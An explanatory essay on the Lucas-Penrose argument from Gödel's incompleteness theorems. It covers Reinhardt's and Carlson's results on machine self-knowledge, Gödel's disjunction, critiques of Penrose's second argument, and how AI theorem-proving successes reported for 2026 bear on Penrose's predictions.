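The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a 1996 reply that other mathematicians and computers could help Lucas if a machine's program is too complex for him to work out its Gödel sentence alone. But they would still have to prove the machine consistent, and Benacerraf's reasoning also applies to a whole profession, with "we" in place of "I".

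### What a machine could know about itself

The paradox in Benacerraf's appendix left it unclear whether anyone could state his conclusion without contradiction. In the mid-1980s the logician William Reinhardt showed how to do so. Cheng sets out the results, following Koellner closely.

Reinhardt worked in the language of arithmetic with an added symbol K, read as "the idealised mathematician can know that". K attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. It does not express a property of the numbers that stand for sentences, so Gödel's numbering cannot produce a sentence that denies its own knowability, and the paradox does not arise. The axioms credit the idealised mathematician with a great deal:

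- She knows every truth of logic and the axioms of PA.
- If she knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she knows ψ. In symbols, K(φ → ψ) ∧ Kφ → Kψ.
- Whatever she knows is true: Kφ → φ.
- If she knows something, she knows that she knows it: Kφ → KKφ.
- She knows that all these principles hold.

A fuller version of the system adds the usual axioms for arithmetical truth. Th(Mₑ) is the set of arithmetical sentences that Turing machine number e prints. "K = Th(Mₑ)" means that she can know an arithmetical sentence exactly when this machine prints it.

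Reinhardt proved that a mathematician cannot know, of any particular machine, that it prints exactly the statements she can know. Since she knows that whatever she knows is true, she would also know that the machine prints only truths. She would then know that the machine is consistent and, by Gödel's reasoning, that its Gödel sentence is true. The machine would therefore have to print that sentence, which a consistent machine cannot do.

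He also proved that no contradiction follows from supposing that some machine in fact matches her. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved the stronger result that she can consistently know that some machine matches her, as long as she does not know which. Written formally, "she knows that some machine matches her" and "there is some machine that she knows matches her" differ in the order of two symbols. Similarly, a woman who has lost her keys at home knows that they are in some room, but there is no room that she knows they are in.

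| Claim | In symbols | Together with the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mathematician | ∃e (K = Th(Mₑ)) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine matches her | K ∃e (K = Th(Mₑ)) | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a machine that she knows to match her | ∃e K(K = Th(Mₑ)) | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

Even if a person's mind is a machine, she cannot find out which one by checking every machine in turn. Cheng points out that, by a general theorem of Henry Rice, no program can separate the machines that match her from those that do not.

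Carlson's mathematician meets Lucas's requirement that a rational agent believe in its own consistency, because she knows that everything she knows is true. She may still be a machine. If machine number e matches her, the second incompleteness theorem implies that she cannot know the arithmetical sentence expressing that machine's consistency. She could infer that sentence from the consistency of her own knowledge only if she knew that machine number e matched her. Samuel Alexander showed in 2014 that a machine can instead know its own program, provided it does not know that everything it knows is true.

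A consistency proof shows that nobody can refute mechanism from these axioms, though it does not make mechanism likely. The axioms already yield Gödel's theorems, since PA proves them, and they treat the mathematician as perfectly logical and completely trusting of her own knowledge. Refuting mechanism therefore requires a further premise about the mind.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had come to a similar position long before Lucas wrote. He gave the Gibbs Lecture, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, at Brown University on 26 December 1951. In it he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them. He added that both might be true.

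Suppose the first half is false, so some machine prints exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can prove. People, in the idealised sense, prove only truths, so the machine is consistent. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and the machine does not print it, so people cannot prove it. They cannot disprove it either, because it is true. Whether it is true is therefore an absolutely unsolvable problem.

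Gödel's theorem does not establish either half separately. It leaves the first open because a machine might match us without our being able to prove that it does. *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011) quotes a passage of the lecture in which Gödel considers a finite rule that produces all the axioms we find evident. We could at most be empirically certain that everything the rule produces is true, as we are of a generalisation that has held in many cases. The mind would then be a machine that cannot fully understand its own working and mistakes this inability for boundlessness. In that case, the sense that we can always go beyond any given system, on which Lucas relies, is an illusion.

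The second half does not follow, because the theorem yields sentences that one system cannot settle but a stronger system can. Cheng gives the standard series, in which PA does not prove its own consistency, second-order arithmetic proves PA's consistency, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. Nobody has shown that any particular sentence escapes every system that people could come to accept.

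Gödel thought that the first half was true and the second false. He shared the mathematician David Hilbert's conviction that humans can solve every mathematical problem. Given the disjunction, this implies that the mind is not a machine. But he had no proof of this optimistic belief about reason, and he claimed to have established only the disjunction. He hoped for more, and told the logician Hao Wang that solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, which include the one in Benacerraf's appendix, would yield a clear proof that mind is not machine.

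Even the disjunction has critics. Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, introducing a 2016 collection of essays on it, wrote that there was a consensus that Gödel's arguments for it were definitive. Avron (2020) doubts this in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, and points out that three essays in that collection, by Koellner, Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson, severely criticise the disjunction. He also lists Boolos, Feferman and Torkel Franzén as critics.

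Avron accepts a purely mathematical version of Gödel's conclusion. No formal system has exactly the truths of arithmetic as its theorems, so any set of arithmetical sentences either differs from the set of truths or differs from the theorems of every formal system. To reach Gödel's own conclusion, we have to apply this to the set of all sentences that human beings can prove, and Avron sees no reason to believe that there is a definite set of such sentences. Most people will never follow the proof of Gödel's theorem, and mathematicians disagree about which methods a proof may use. From the Greeks to Gauss, almost all of them refused to use completed infinite collections in proofs, but most now use them freely.

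Avron also finds a gap in how Gödel's argument uses the word "machine". Mathematicians have good evidence that a Turing machine can carry out any uniform step-by-step procedure. Avron thinks this evidence does not support the separate, stronger claim that a Turing machine can reproduce whatever a physical object such as a brain computes. Gödel needed both claims to extend his conclusion from axioms and rules to brains.

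Avron is right that the disjunction is not a theorem about people. Reinhardt derived it from his axioms only for an idealised mathematician who satisfies them, and mathematics cannot show that human beings approximate such a person. But this objection does not help Lucas and Penrose. If there is no definite set of sentences that humans can prove, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine prints exactly that set, and their conclusion is as unclear as the mechanism they attack.

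Human self-correction raises a related difficulty. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, considers the arithmetical statements that humanity would eventually assert and never withdraw. Even if every physical process involved is computable, there may be no machine that can list these surviving assertions, as the self-correcting program that settles on all the true P-sentences shows. In that case, Gödel's disjunction as he stated it gives no information. Savelyev proves a replacement. Suppose that the surviving assertions include everything PA proves, and that a machine which can withdraw its claims eventually settles on exactly them. Then either some true arithmetical statement cannot be proved from them, or they fail 1-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. Allowing for correction therefore replaces Gödel's own limit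 with another of the same kind.

### Could an unknowable algorithm have evolved?

Penrose took the possibility of an unknowable algorithm seriously. In *Shadows of the Mind* he quotes Gödel's remark that there might exist a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition. Gödel added that people might even discover it by experience, although they could not prove that it was equivalent or that it yielded only truths. Penrose (1996) calls this machine T and restricts it to P-sentences. He grants that T is logically possible but considers its existence very far-fetched, particularly when we ask where it could have come from.

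Natural selection is one possible source of T. T would have to deal correctly with questions that ZF cannot settle, because people who trust ZF can see that its Gödel sentence is true. Our remote ancestors never faced such questions, so being able to answer them cannot have helped anyone survive. Penrose concludes that selection favoured a more general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational.

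The first part of the conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow from it. We explain reading, for example, by general abilities that evolved for other purposes. A mechanist can explain set theory the same way and add that those abilities are computational. Going beyond ZF does not take much sophistication, since a program that accepts ZF and has what Lucas called a "Goedelizing operator" will produce the sentence that Penrose mentions. It is harder to explain how people came to trust ZF, but on Davis's account that took no sudden insight. A non-computational faculty would also need an evolutionary history, in which brains came to exploit undiscovered physics and gained some advantage at each stage.

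The other candidate is deliberate design. Penrose accepts that engineers might build a mathematical robot by methods such as artificial neural networks and simulated evolution, and that the finished program might be almost unimaginably complicated. But the engineers would know the methods. If the methods are computable, he argues, one could use them to construct the formal system that the robot's mathematics amounts to, so T would be knowable.

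This conflates knowing a program with knowing that it is sound. An engineer could write a program that simulates the robots' whole development and prints every P-sentence they ever certify, without being able to prove that all those sentences are true. Reinhardt's theorem rules out only the second kind of knowledge, and Gödel had already allowed that people might find the machine by experience. Penrose therefore needs the robots to suppose that these methods produced them and infer from this that the resulting system is sound, which is the strategy of his second argument.

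Without that argument, the case against T consists of judgements about what is likely. These may reasonably lower someone's confidence in mechanism, but how far depends a lot on how we describe the possibility that T exists. Penrose notes that if T existed, one could construct an absolutely unsolvable problem from it, and he admits that, described this way, the existence of T does "not seem at all out of the question".

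## Does Penrose's second argument escape these objections?

In section 3.16 of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose argues that supposing a machine matches us leads to a contradiction. If he is right, he does not need to argue about how likely T is. Two objections have blocked the argument so far: nobody has shown that a system equal to the human mind is consistent, and I might be such a system without knowing which one. Penrose designed his second argument to avoid both. He supposes that he is F, without examining F or claiming to know that he is F, and tries to derive a contradiction from that alone.

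### The argument step by step

In the book, robots carry out the argument by reasoning about how engineers built them. Penrose restated it in 1996 in a single paragraph, where "I am F" is short for the claim that F contains every method of mathematical proof available to human beings. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
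3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. I am supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F′), and G(F′) is true.
5. I have now shown that *if I am F, then G(F′) is true*. Call this conditional C. It no longer depends on the supposition, so C is something I can prove.
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can prove, so F proves C.
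7. F′ contains F and also has "I am F" as an axiom, so G(F′) follows from C in F′. This contradicts step 4.
8. So I am not F. The reasoning used nothing special about F, so no formal system contains all my methods of proof.

Suppose someone hands me a program ten million lines long and tells me it does mathematics exactly as I do. Lucas would have to establish that the program is consistent before he could assert its Gödel sentence, and he could hardly do that by reading it. Penrose's second argument doesn't require me to read the program. If it does mathematics as I do, it is as reliable as I am, and step 2 requires nothing more.

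Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's, and wrote that "no knockdown refutation immediately presents itself". Steps 5 to 7 are the clever part, because they let the larger system F′ prove its own Gödel sentence. One would expect the assumption "I am F" to let F′ prove only the Gödel sentence of the smaller system F, which is harmless.

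Chalmers's version starts from "I *know* that I am F", so it shows at most that nobody could know this. He thought even this would threaten artificial intelligence, since it would rule out discovering by experiment which system we are. Penrose insisted that he needs only "I am F". The difference matters because Penrose's version, if it works, would refute mechanism. Benacerraf and Reinhardt had already shown that I cannot know which machine I am, and that result is compatible with mechanism.

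### Can a reasoner trust itself?

Chalmers and Daryl McCullough, another reviewer of *Shadows*, attack step 2. They argue that anyone who is certain that his own reasoning is sound falls into contradiction, whether or not he is a machine.

Chalmers gives a derivation that McCullough suggested to him, adapted from a result by the logician Martin Löb. It concerns any reasoner who can do elementary arithmetic and knows that he draws the simple logical consequences of his beliefs. Whenever this reasoner is certain of something, he is certain that he believes it, and he knows this about himself. He is also certain that his beliefs contain no contradiction. Gödel's construction supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G".

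1. Suppose the reasoner believes G. Then he also believes that he believes G. But G is equivalent to "I do not believe G", so he believes that too, and his beliefs contain a contradiction.
2. So if his beliefs contain no contradiction, he does not believe G. He can follow this reasoning himself, and so he is certain of it.
3. He is certain that his beliefs contain no contradiction. He is therefore certain that he does not believe G.
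4. "I do not believe G" is equivalent to G, so he is certain of G.
5. Since he is certain of G, he is certain that he believes G. This contradicts step 3.

Penrose derives a contradiction and rejects the assumption "I am F". But a similar contradiction follows without that assumption, from the certainty that one is sound, and its derivation does not mention a program or a formal system. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has rejected the wrong assumption.

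McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates the point with an imaginary experiment. Probes in a person's brain detect her beliefs. If she believes the answer to a question is yes, a "yes" light flashes, and if she believes it is no, a "no" light flashes. The experimenter asks her whether the "no" light will flash. However hard she thinks, either answer she settles on will be wrong. As long as she has no belief about it, the correct answer is no, but she cannot believe this without making it false. If she were certain that her beliefs were always correct, she could work out that the light would not flash, and she would then be mistaken.

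McCullough also points out that Gödel's reasoning applies to some theories whose theorems no machine can list. One example is ZFC together with every true sentence of arithmetic. This theory has a Gödel sentence and, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. So if Penrose's reasoning succeeded, McCullough argues, it would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including one based on the non-computable physics that Penrose hopes for.

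### Penrose's answer: only P-sentences

Penrose found it hard to believe that mathematicians cannot consistently trust their own proofs. He replied that the contradiction arises only when a reasoner makes claims about every kind of sentence, and that he had been careful in section 3.16 to consider only P-sentences, which are claims that a particular computation never halts.

Penrose supports this with an imaginary reasoner, B, that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true, which no machine could do. In private, B may think about anything, including the fact that everything it asserts is true. Chalmers's construction produces a sentence equivalent to "B does not assert this sentence". Since B is not a machine, this sentence is not a claim about a computation, so it is not a P-sentence, and B never has to decide whether to assert it. Penrose compares limiting B's assertions to P-sentences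 with the restriction that saved set theory from paradox, under which mathematicians can reason safely about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

This is a good but limited answer to Chalmers and McCullough. Trusting one's own soundness is not in itself contradictory. Carlson's idealised mathematician, for example, also trusts all her own knowledge without contradiction.

But the restriction also blocks Penrose's own argument. If "everything I can prove" covers only P-sentences, then "I am F" means that F proves exactly the P-sentences I can prove. G(F′) is a P-sentence, but C is not, because C begins with "if I am F", which is a claim about what a person can prove, not about whether a computation halts. So F no longer has to prove C to match me, and step 6 fails. If F does not prove C, then F′ does not prove G(F′), and no contradiction follows.

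Step 3 fails too. F′ proves a P-sentence X exactly when F proves "if I am F, then X". I can know that F is right about P-sentences without knowing that it is right about these conditionals, so I cannot conclude that F′ is sound. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that the argument fails at the same two steps when restricted to sentences of arithmetic in general.

The conditional C is closer to the paradoxical sentences than it looks. G(F′) is equivalent to "F′ does not prove G(F′)", and F′ proves G(F′) exactly when F proves C. So C is equivalent to "if I am F, then F does not prove C". If I am F, what F proves is what I can prove, so C is also equivalent to this:

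*If I am F, then I cannot prove C.*

Now put any other statement in place of "I am F", and call the result D:

*If Paris is in France, then I cannot prove D.*

Let D be the sentence "If Paris is in France, then I cannot prove D." Suppose Paris is in France. If I could prove D, then D would be true, so I could not prove it. So I cannot prove D. This shows that if Paris is in France, then I cannot prove D, which is D itself. I have therefore proved D, so D is true and I can prove it. But both can hold only if Paris is not in France.

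This reasoning would refute any statement. It uses the same two principles as Penrose's argument, that whatever I can prove is true and that whatever I have just proved is something I can prove. These principles cannot both hold without restriction, though each sounds like a truism. The restriction to P-sentences rules out the argument about Paris, since D is not a P-sentence, and rules out the argument about F for the same reason.

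In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar difficulty for all the Gödelian arguments, using a paradox much like the one in Benacerraf's appendix. He suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent. He thinks the inconsistency is harmless in ordinary use, but that no serious philosophical argument can rest on the concept.

Penrose could fall back on the version in the book, where the robots mark the P-sentences they would accept on the supposition that a given procedure produced them. Anyone who knows the procedure can simulate the robots and produce a list, H, of the marked sentences. The robots are supposed to be certain that if the supposition is true, everything on H is true. They can then infer, on the same supposition, that H does not contain its own Gödel sentence. The Gödel sentence is equivalent to that claim, so they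 mark the sentence, and it goes on H. If the supposition is true, H therefore contains a falsehood.

The restriction does not protect the robots. For a machine, "this program never prints that sentence" *is* a P-sentence, and B avoided the problem only because it was not a machine. So a machine makes a mistake if it takes its true program as a premise and remains certain of whatever it infers from it. A mechanist can accept this. To refute him, Penrose has to add that an idealised mathematician in the same position would be certain and also right. The obvious support for this is the general principle that I can always rely on what I have proved, but the same principle was also used to "refute" the claim that Paris is in France.

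### Supplying a theory of truth and knowledge

Stern reconstructs Penrose's restatement line by line, using a symbol K for "the idealised human mind can prove". If K applies to every sentence, including those that contain K, then each line follows from the two principles just mentioned. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 had already shown that these principles are inconsistent with even very weak arithmetic. So the reconstructed argument is valid, but its premises contradict one another. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro had made the same point in 2003. The logician Per Lindström, who wrote about the argument in 2001 and 2006, also judged it inconclusive, though he thought it less clear exactly why.

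One standard way to avoid such paradoxes is to divide knowledge into ranks. Knowledge of rank 0 covers only arithmetic, knowledge of rank 1 also covers sentences about rank 0 knowledge, and so on. Suppose F matches my rank 0 knowledge. "I am F" is a claim about rank 0 knowledge, so I know C only at rank 1, and F need not match my rank 1 knowledge. If we choose a stronger system that does match it, the corresponding conditional belongs to rank 2. The argument therefore does not reach its conclusion at any rank, as Shapiro also observed.

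Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, is more generous to Penrose. He accepts that Penrose needs notions of truth and provability without ranks, which apply to sentences containing those same notions, and looks for a consistent theory of them. He starts from DT, a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. DT separates "determinate" sentences, which are either true or false, from the rest. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is not. In DT, one may infer from a sentence that it is true only if the sentence is determinate. Koellner adds a predicate K for what the idealised mind can prove, with a similar condition, and calls the result DTK.

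Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. "I am F" is a claim about all sentences, including indeterminate ones, and is itself indeterminate. Step 3 fails because one cannot infer from the supposition "I am F" that this axiom of F′ is true. Step 5 fails because C is also indeterminate, and deriving C does not establish that I know it.

Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK but that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of it. The result still holds when he strengthens the principles about provability. He also argues that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help Penrose, but this is not a proof, since nobody can survey every possible theory of truth.

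Stern adds that the argument needs more assumptions than Koellner's reconstruction supplies. F′ contains whatever follows from its axioms, so to show that F′ is sound we have to assume that truth is preserved when one sentence follows from others. We also have to assume that truth behaves normally for sentences of arithmetic. These assumptions are inconsistent with the rule that lets us infer from any sentence that it is true. Stern also proves that without the assumption that truth is preserved in inference, the remaining principles do not refute mechanism.

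### Two partial successes

*Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) shows that KF, a theory of truth named for Saul Kripke and Feferman, yields the proof Gödel hoped for, though not by Penrose's route. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended KF as a solution to the paradoxes.

Let λ be the liar sentence, which is equivalent to "λ is not true", and suppose that I am F, where F uses ordinary logic and so proves "λ or not λ". Whatever I can prove is true, so "λ or not λ" is true. In KF, if "P or Q" is true, then P is true or Q is true, so either λ or its negation is true. Whatever is true in KF also holds, so each alternative implies that λ does not hold. But if λ does not hold, then λ is true, and so λ holds. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

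The proof is correct, but it shows little about minds. It works because KF proves "λ or not λ" but does not count it as true. Any system with ordinary logic proves this sentence, so no such system can match a mind that proves only what KF counts as true. The proof uses neither Gödel's theorem nor mathematical insight. KF also cannot prove that the conclusion, "the mind is not a machine", is true. Stern himself finds the argument unconvincing because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

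Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, try to rescue more of Penrose's own reasoning. They read "I am F" as a claim about arithmetical sentences only. This makes it determinate, and they argue that it also justifies both steps that Koellner rejected. But their conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. It says that if some formal system derives exactly the arithmetical truths that people can know, then people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. They call the argument "partially inconclusive".

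Two years later, Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, set out what this implies. Compare any formal system with the idealised human mind. One of three things must be the case:

- The mind knows an arithmetical sentence that the system does not prove.
- The system proves an arithmetical sentence that the mind cannot know.
- They agree on arithmetic, and the mind knows a sentence outside arithmetic that the system does not prove.

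They conclude that mind and machine always differ, but not that the mind is always better. If the system proves more arithmetic than the mind can know, the mind cannot know that the system is consistent.

This does not refute the disputed thesis, which concerns mathematics. A machine could still match the idealised mathematician on every sentence of arithmetic. The extra sentence that the mind knows belongs to the part of DTK's language that goes beyond arithmetic, so it is about truth, knowledge or determinateness. Lucas and Penrose promised an arithmetical truth that people can see and the machine cannot prove. Corradini and Galvan also derive the stronger claim that no system matches the mind on all sentences, arithmetical or not, but that claim is indeterminate, so it does not count as knowledge in DTK.

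### Why so few critics have discussed it

Cheng and Koellner both call the second argument the most sophisticated of the anti-mechanist arguments, and Cheng also calls it the most promising. A critic can answer Lucas by asking how he knows that F is consistent. In his second argument, Penrose answers that question by assuming that what we can prove is true, which most people would accept about themselves. To find the fault, a critic has to show that this assumption is dangerous when applied to sentences about one's own proofs, which takes some acquaintance with the paradoxes of truth and knowledge.

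Many readers never reached Penrose's second argument. When the journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on *Shadows*, only Chalmers discussed the argument in detail, and he remarked that most commentators seemed to have missed it because Penrose had buried it so deeply. It comes near the end of a long chapter, as a story about robots and the procedures that produced them. Penrose was puzzled, because he had directed readers to an imaginary dialogue in section 3.23 that summarizes it. Two other commentators, McDermott and Hans Moravec, mentioned the dialogue but did not address the argument.

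Penrose himself may also have drawn attention away from the second argument. In the same reply he wrote that he did not regard it as the "real" Gödelian reason for rejecting computationalism, and he returned to the simpler argument about what mathematicians can know to be sound. But he said he would like to read a professional logician's commentary on the second argument. Lindström published his first paper on it five years later.

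## Do machines that prove theorems count against the argument?

Lucas and Penrose argued about every possible machine, so their reasoning does not depend on how good computers were when they wrote. But Penrose also described what he expected of real machines, and we can now check those expectations. By December 2026 computer programs could converse fluently on almost any subject and explain Gödel's theorem, and they had proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. These achievements count heavily against Penrose's account of human understanding, but much less against the deduction from Gödel's theorem, which compares everything a machine would ever print with everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove.

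### What Penrose expected of machines

The imaginary dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind* features a robot called MJC, whose mathematical understanding is a little better than any human's. It talks easily with its maker, follows a Gödelian argument about its own construction, and goes mad at the end. In his 1996 reply, Penrose explained that he gave the robot these abilities only to derive a contradiction from them. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue".

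Penrose made a related prediction in reply to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who had pointed out that a person says and does only finitely many things in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of them. Penrose replied that a program that merely stores its answers would need one for every question, every follow-up question, and so on. If a questioner can choose among a thousand questions at each turn, a table covering ten turns needs about 10³⁰ entries. For mathematical questions, whoever fills in the table must also understand the mathematics. He concluded that "sensitive enough questioning" would usually expose a computer that had no real understanding.

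He was just as firm about artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he called it "simply wrong" to claim that networks trained for long enough will begin to develop qualities that look like human understanding. Observation can test that claim because it is about how machines will appear.

To get his predictions from Gödel's theorem, Penrose also has to assume that the ability the theorem supposedly reveals is understanding in general, that people use it in ordinary conversation, and that people could tell when a machine lacks it. If a prediction fails, the mistake may be in one of these assumptions rather than in his deduction from the theorem.

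### The record in 2026

The science writer Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, doubts that digital computers can reproduce everything a brain does, but he wrote in September that language models "appear to have sailed through" Turing's imitation game. He added that seeming like a mind is not the same as having one. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that the models have passed and still deny that they are intelligent. But Penrose had predicted that the machines would not even seem intelligent.

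Penrose was right that stored answers could not produce such conversation, but a language model has no table of answers, so the size such a table would need is no obstacle to it. The model computes each word of its reply from a large, fixed set of numbers adjusted during training, and it can respond to questions nobody has asked before.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that current models can also talk about Gödel's theorem, self-reference and themselves "better than most humans". He takes *The Emperor's New Mind* to claim that AI could never work, because no program could capture something about Gödel's theorem and self-reference. He thinks this is wrong and says most experts agree with him. His evidence is that engineers never had to build in anything about self-reference, because the models gained this ability from the same training that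 lets them talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics. He leaves open whether Penrose is right about consciousness and exotic physics.

A defender of Penrose could say that the models learned to talk about Gödel from human textbooks, and that the understanding belongs to the people who wrote them. This is harder to maintain about proofs that nobody had written:

- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, one of a run of results that Fortune (2026) traces back to mid-2025.
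- On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. They showed that the equations describing how fluids flow can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports.
- On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, note that many people regard it as the most important problem in mathematics.

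People contributed to this work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and points out that OpenAI's paper describes it as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Even so, open problems are among the most sensitive forms of questioning that mathematics offers.

Penrose has not changed his view of consciousness. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* reported, after reasoning models had appeared, that he said such devices are not conscious and will not be "unless they bring new ideas". If he meant this as a test, the proofs of 2026 are obvious candidates for passing it. In an undated interview for the University of Oxford, he said that computation would neither evoke consciousness nor do the things he believes consciousness is used for. The machines' successes bear on what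 consciousness is needed for, though not on whether the machines are conscious. Penrose's main example of something that needs consciousness was understanding mathematics.

### Why these theorems do not refute the deduction

OpenAI checked its Navier–Stokes proof with Lean, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. Lean is a programming language in which people and machines can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its axioms and rules make up a formal system, and every proof it accepts is a proof in that system. If that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence has no proof in it, however many agents search for one.

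Lean's system is stronger than ZF, the set theory that Penrose used as an example. It can prove that ZF is consistent, so it can also prove ZF's Gödel sentence, which ZF cannot. Lucas would have asked about the Gödel sentence of Lean's own system.

Unlike Lean, the AI agents also write ordinary prose, in which they make mistakes, and everything they have ever asserted, taken together, is very probably inconsistent. Gödel's theorem sets no limit on an inconsistent collection of sentences, but nobody would claim that such a collection matches the idealised mathematician, who asserts only truths. The proofs that Lean accepts are a better comparison, because Lean's approval plays the same role as the mark that Penrose's robots attach to their unassailable assertions.

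The Riemann hypothesis shows why even success on this scale doesn't affect the deduction. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it holds if and only if a certain inequality about divisors holds for every whole number, and a program can test the numbers in turn and halt if the inequality fails for one of them. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and for 167 years nobody knew whether such a program would run forever, until an AI proof settled the question. Fortune describes AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow".

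Every formal proof is finite, so an idealised mathematician with unlimited time can work through any proof in a system she trusts. She could therefore prove whatever a machine proves in such a system. Lucas and Penrose need only one truth that she can establish and the machine cannot, and no list of the machine's theorems, however long, rules that out. Likewise, the poor performance of computers in 1961 was no evidence for Lucas, since a better program might have done more.

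### What the successes do change

Evidence about real machines can still make mechanism more or less plausible. Penrose made this point in his reply to Maudlin, arguing that if we could learn nothing from a person's finite output about whether the person is a computer, then we could learn nothing about the laws of physics from finitely many observations of the solar system. His reply is good, and it applies equally to observations that favour mechanism.

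Two of Penrose's supporting arguments are now much weaker. In the first, from 1989, he argued that mathematicians cannot be following an unfathomable algorithm, because they accept a proof only when they can break it down into simple steps. But a modern language model is an algorithm consisting of an enormous collection of numbers that nobody can read as a set of mathematical rules. People have nevertheless used such models to help produce proofs that Lean can check one small step at a time. An unfathomable process can therefore produce clear reasoning, so the clarity of human proofs is not evidence that the process behind them is simple or non-computational.

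Penrose's other argument was that neither natural selection nor deliberate design could plausibly have produced an algorithm able to handle advanced mathematics. Engineers have since obtained much of that ability by training neural networks, one of the methods he had considered. Training is not an exact parallel to evolution, because language models learn from a vast body of human writing, including mathematics, and our remote ancestors had nothing of the sort. But the models do show that one computational process can acquire general abilities and apply them to problems very different from most of what it learned.

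The successes of theorem-proving machines don't show that some machine matches the idealised mathematician, or that she could never recognise such a machine's consistency. A mechanist still needs both claims to reconcile mechanism with Gödel's theorem, and they are as hard to test as before.

### A machine that teaches Gödel's theorem

The philosopher Theodor Nenu argues that AI can discredit the argument more directly. In *The Algorithmicity of Mathematical Cognition*, Nenu (2024) considers a test proposed by fellow philosopher Peter Millican, in which a program has to help its users understand an advanced academic subject. Suppose the subject is metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal systems, and the program satisfies expert logicians over long conversations. Nenu holds that such a program would genuinely understand Gödel's results, so a computer could have the understanding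 that Lucas and Penrose thought impossible for one. Their argument would then have to contain an error, even if nobody could identify the step that fails.

This is a valid way to refute an argument. Zeno of Elea argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. Anyone who sees Achilles pass the tortoise knows that Zeno's argument contains a mistake, even if they can't identify it.

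A machine that proves theorems counts against the argument only if it does what the argument says no machine can do. Lucas denied that a consistent machine could produce its own Gödel sentence as true, but he never denied that a machine could teach Gödel's theorem. To test his claim, someone would have to give a machine tutor a complete description of itself and ask whether the Gödel sentence for its own mathematical assertions is true. The right answer is that the sentence is true if those assertions are consistent. A human professor who was given a program that matched her own mathematical abilities, but didn't know that it did, could do no better. Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections already imply that the tutor and the professor are in the same position, and the tutor's skill adds nothing to those objections.

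Nenu's argument is stronger against Penrose, who believed that people see the truth of Gödel sentences through understanding, which no computation has. A tutor that answers experts' follow-up questions and corrects their mistakes does what Penrose thought required understanding. He could reply that the tutor only imitates understanding, but then he would have to withdraw his claim that sensitive questioning will usually expose a machine that does not understand.

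Nenu also objects that Lucas and Penrose rely on an ill-defined idea of an idealised mathematical mind and a psychologically implausible picture of the algorithms behind our mathematical abilities. Language models illustrate the second complaint. At the lowest level they only do arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which looks nothing like deriving theorems from axioms. A person who doesn't feel like a theorem-printing machine may still be running a very different sort of algorithm.

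### Proof without understanding

In December 2026 De Toffoli and Duede argued that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians value proofs because a reader can in principle check one for herself, without trusting anyone else, and because proofs contain ideas that others can use. De Toffoli and Duede think AI proofs fall short because a formal proof can establish that a theorem is correct without giving any human being this kind of grasp. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, had already argued that language models would not be a neutral tool for mathematicians and would radically change how people do mathematics.

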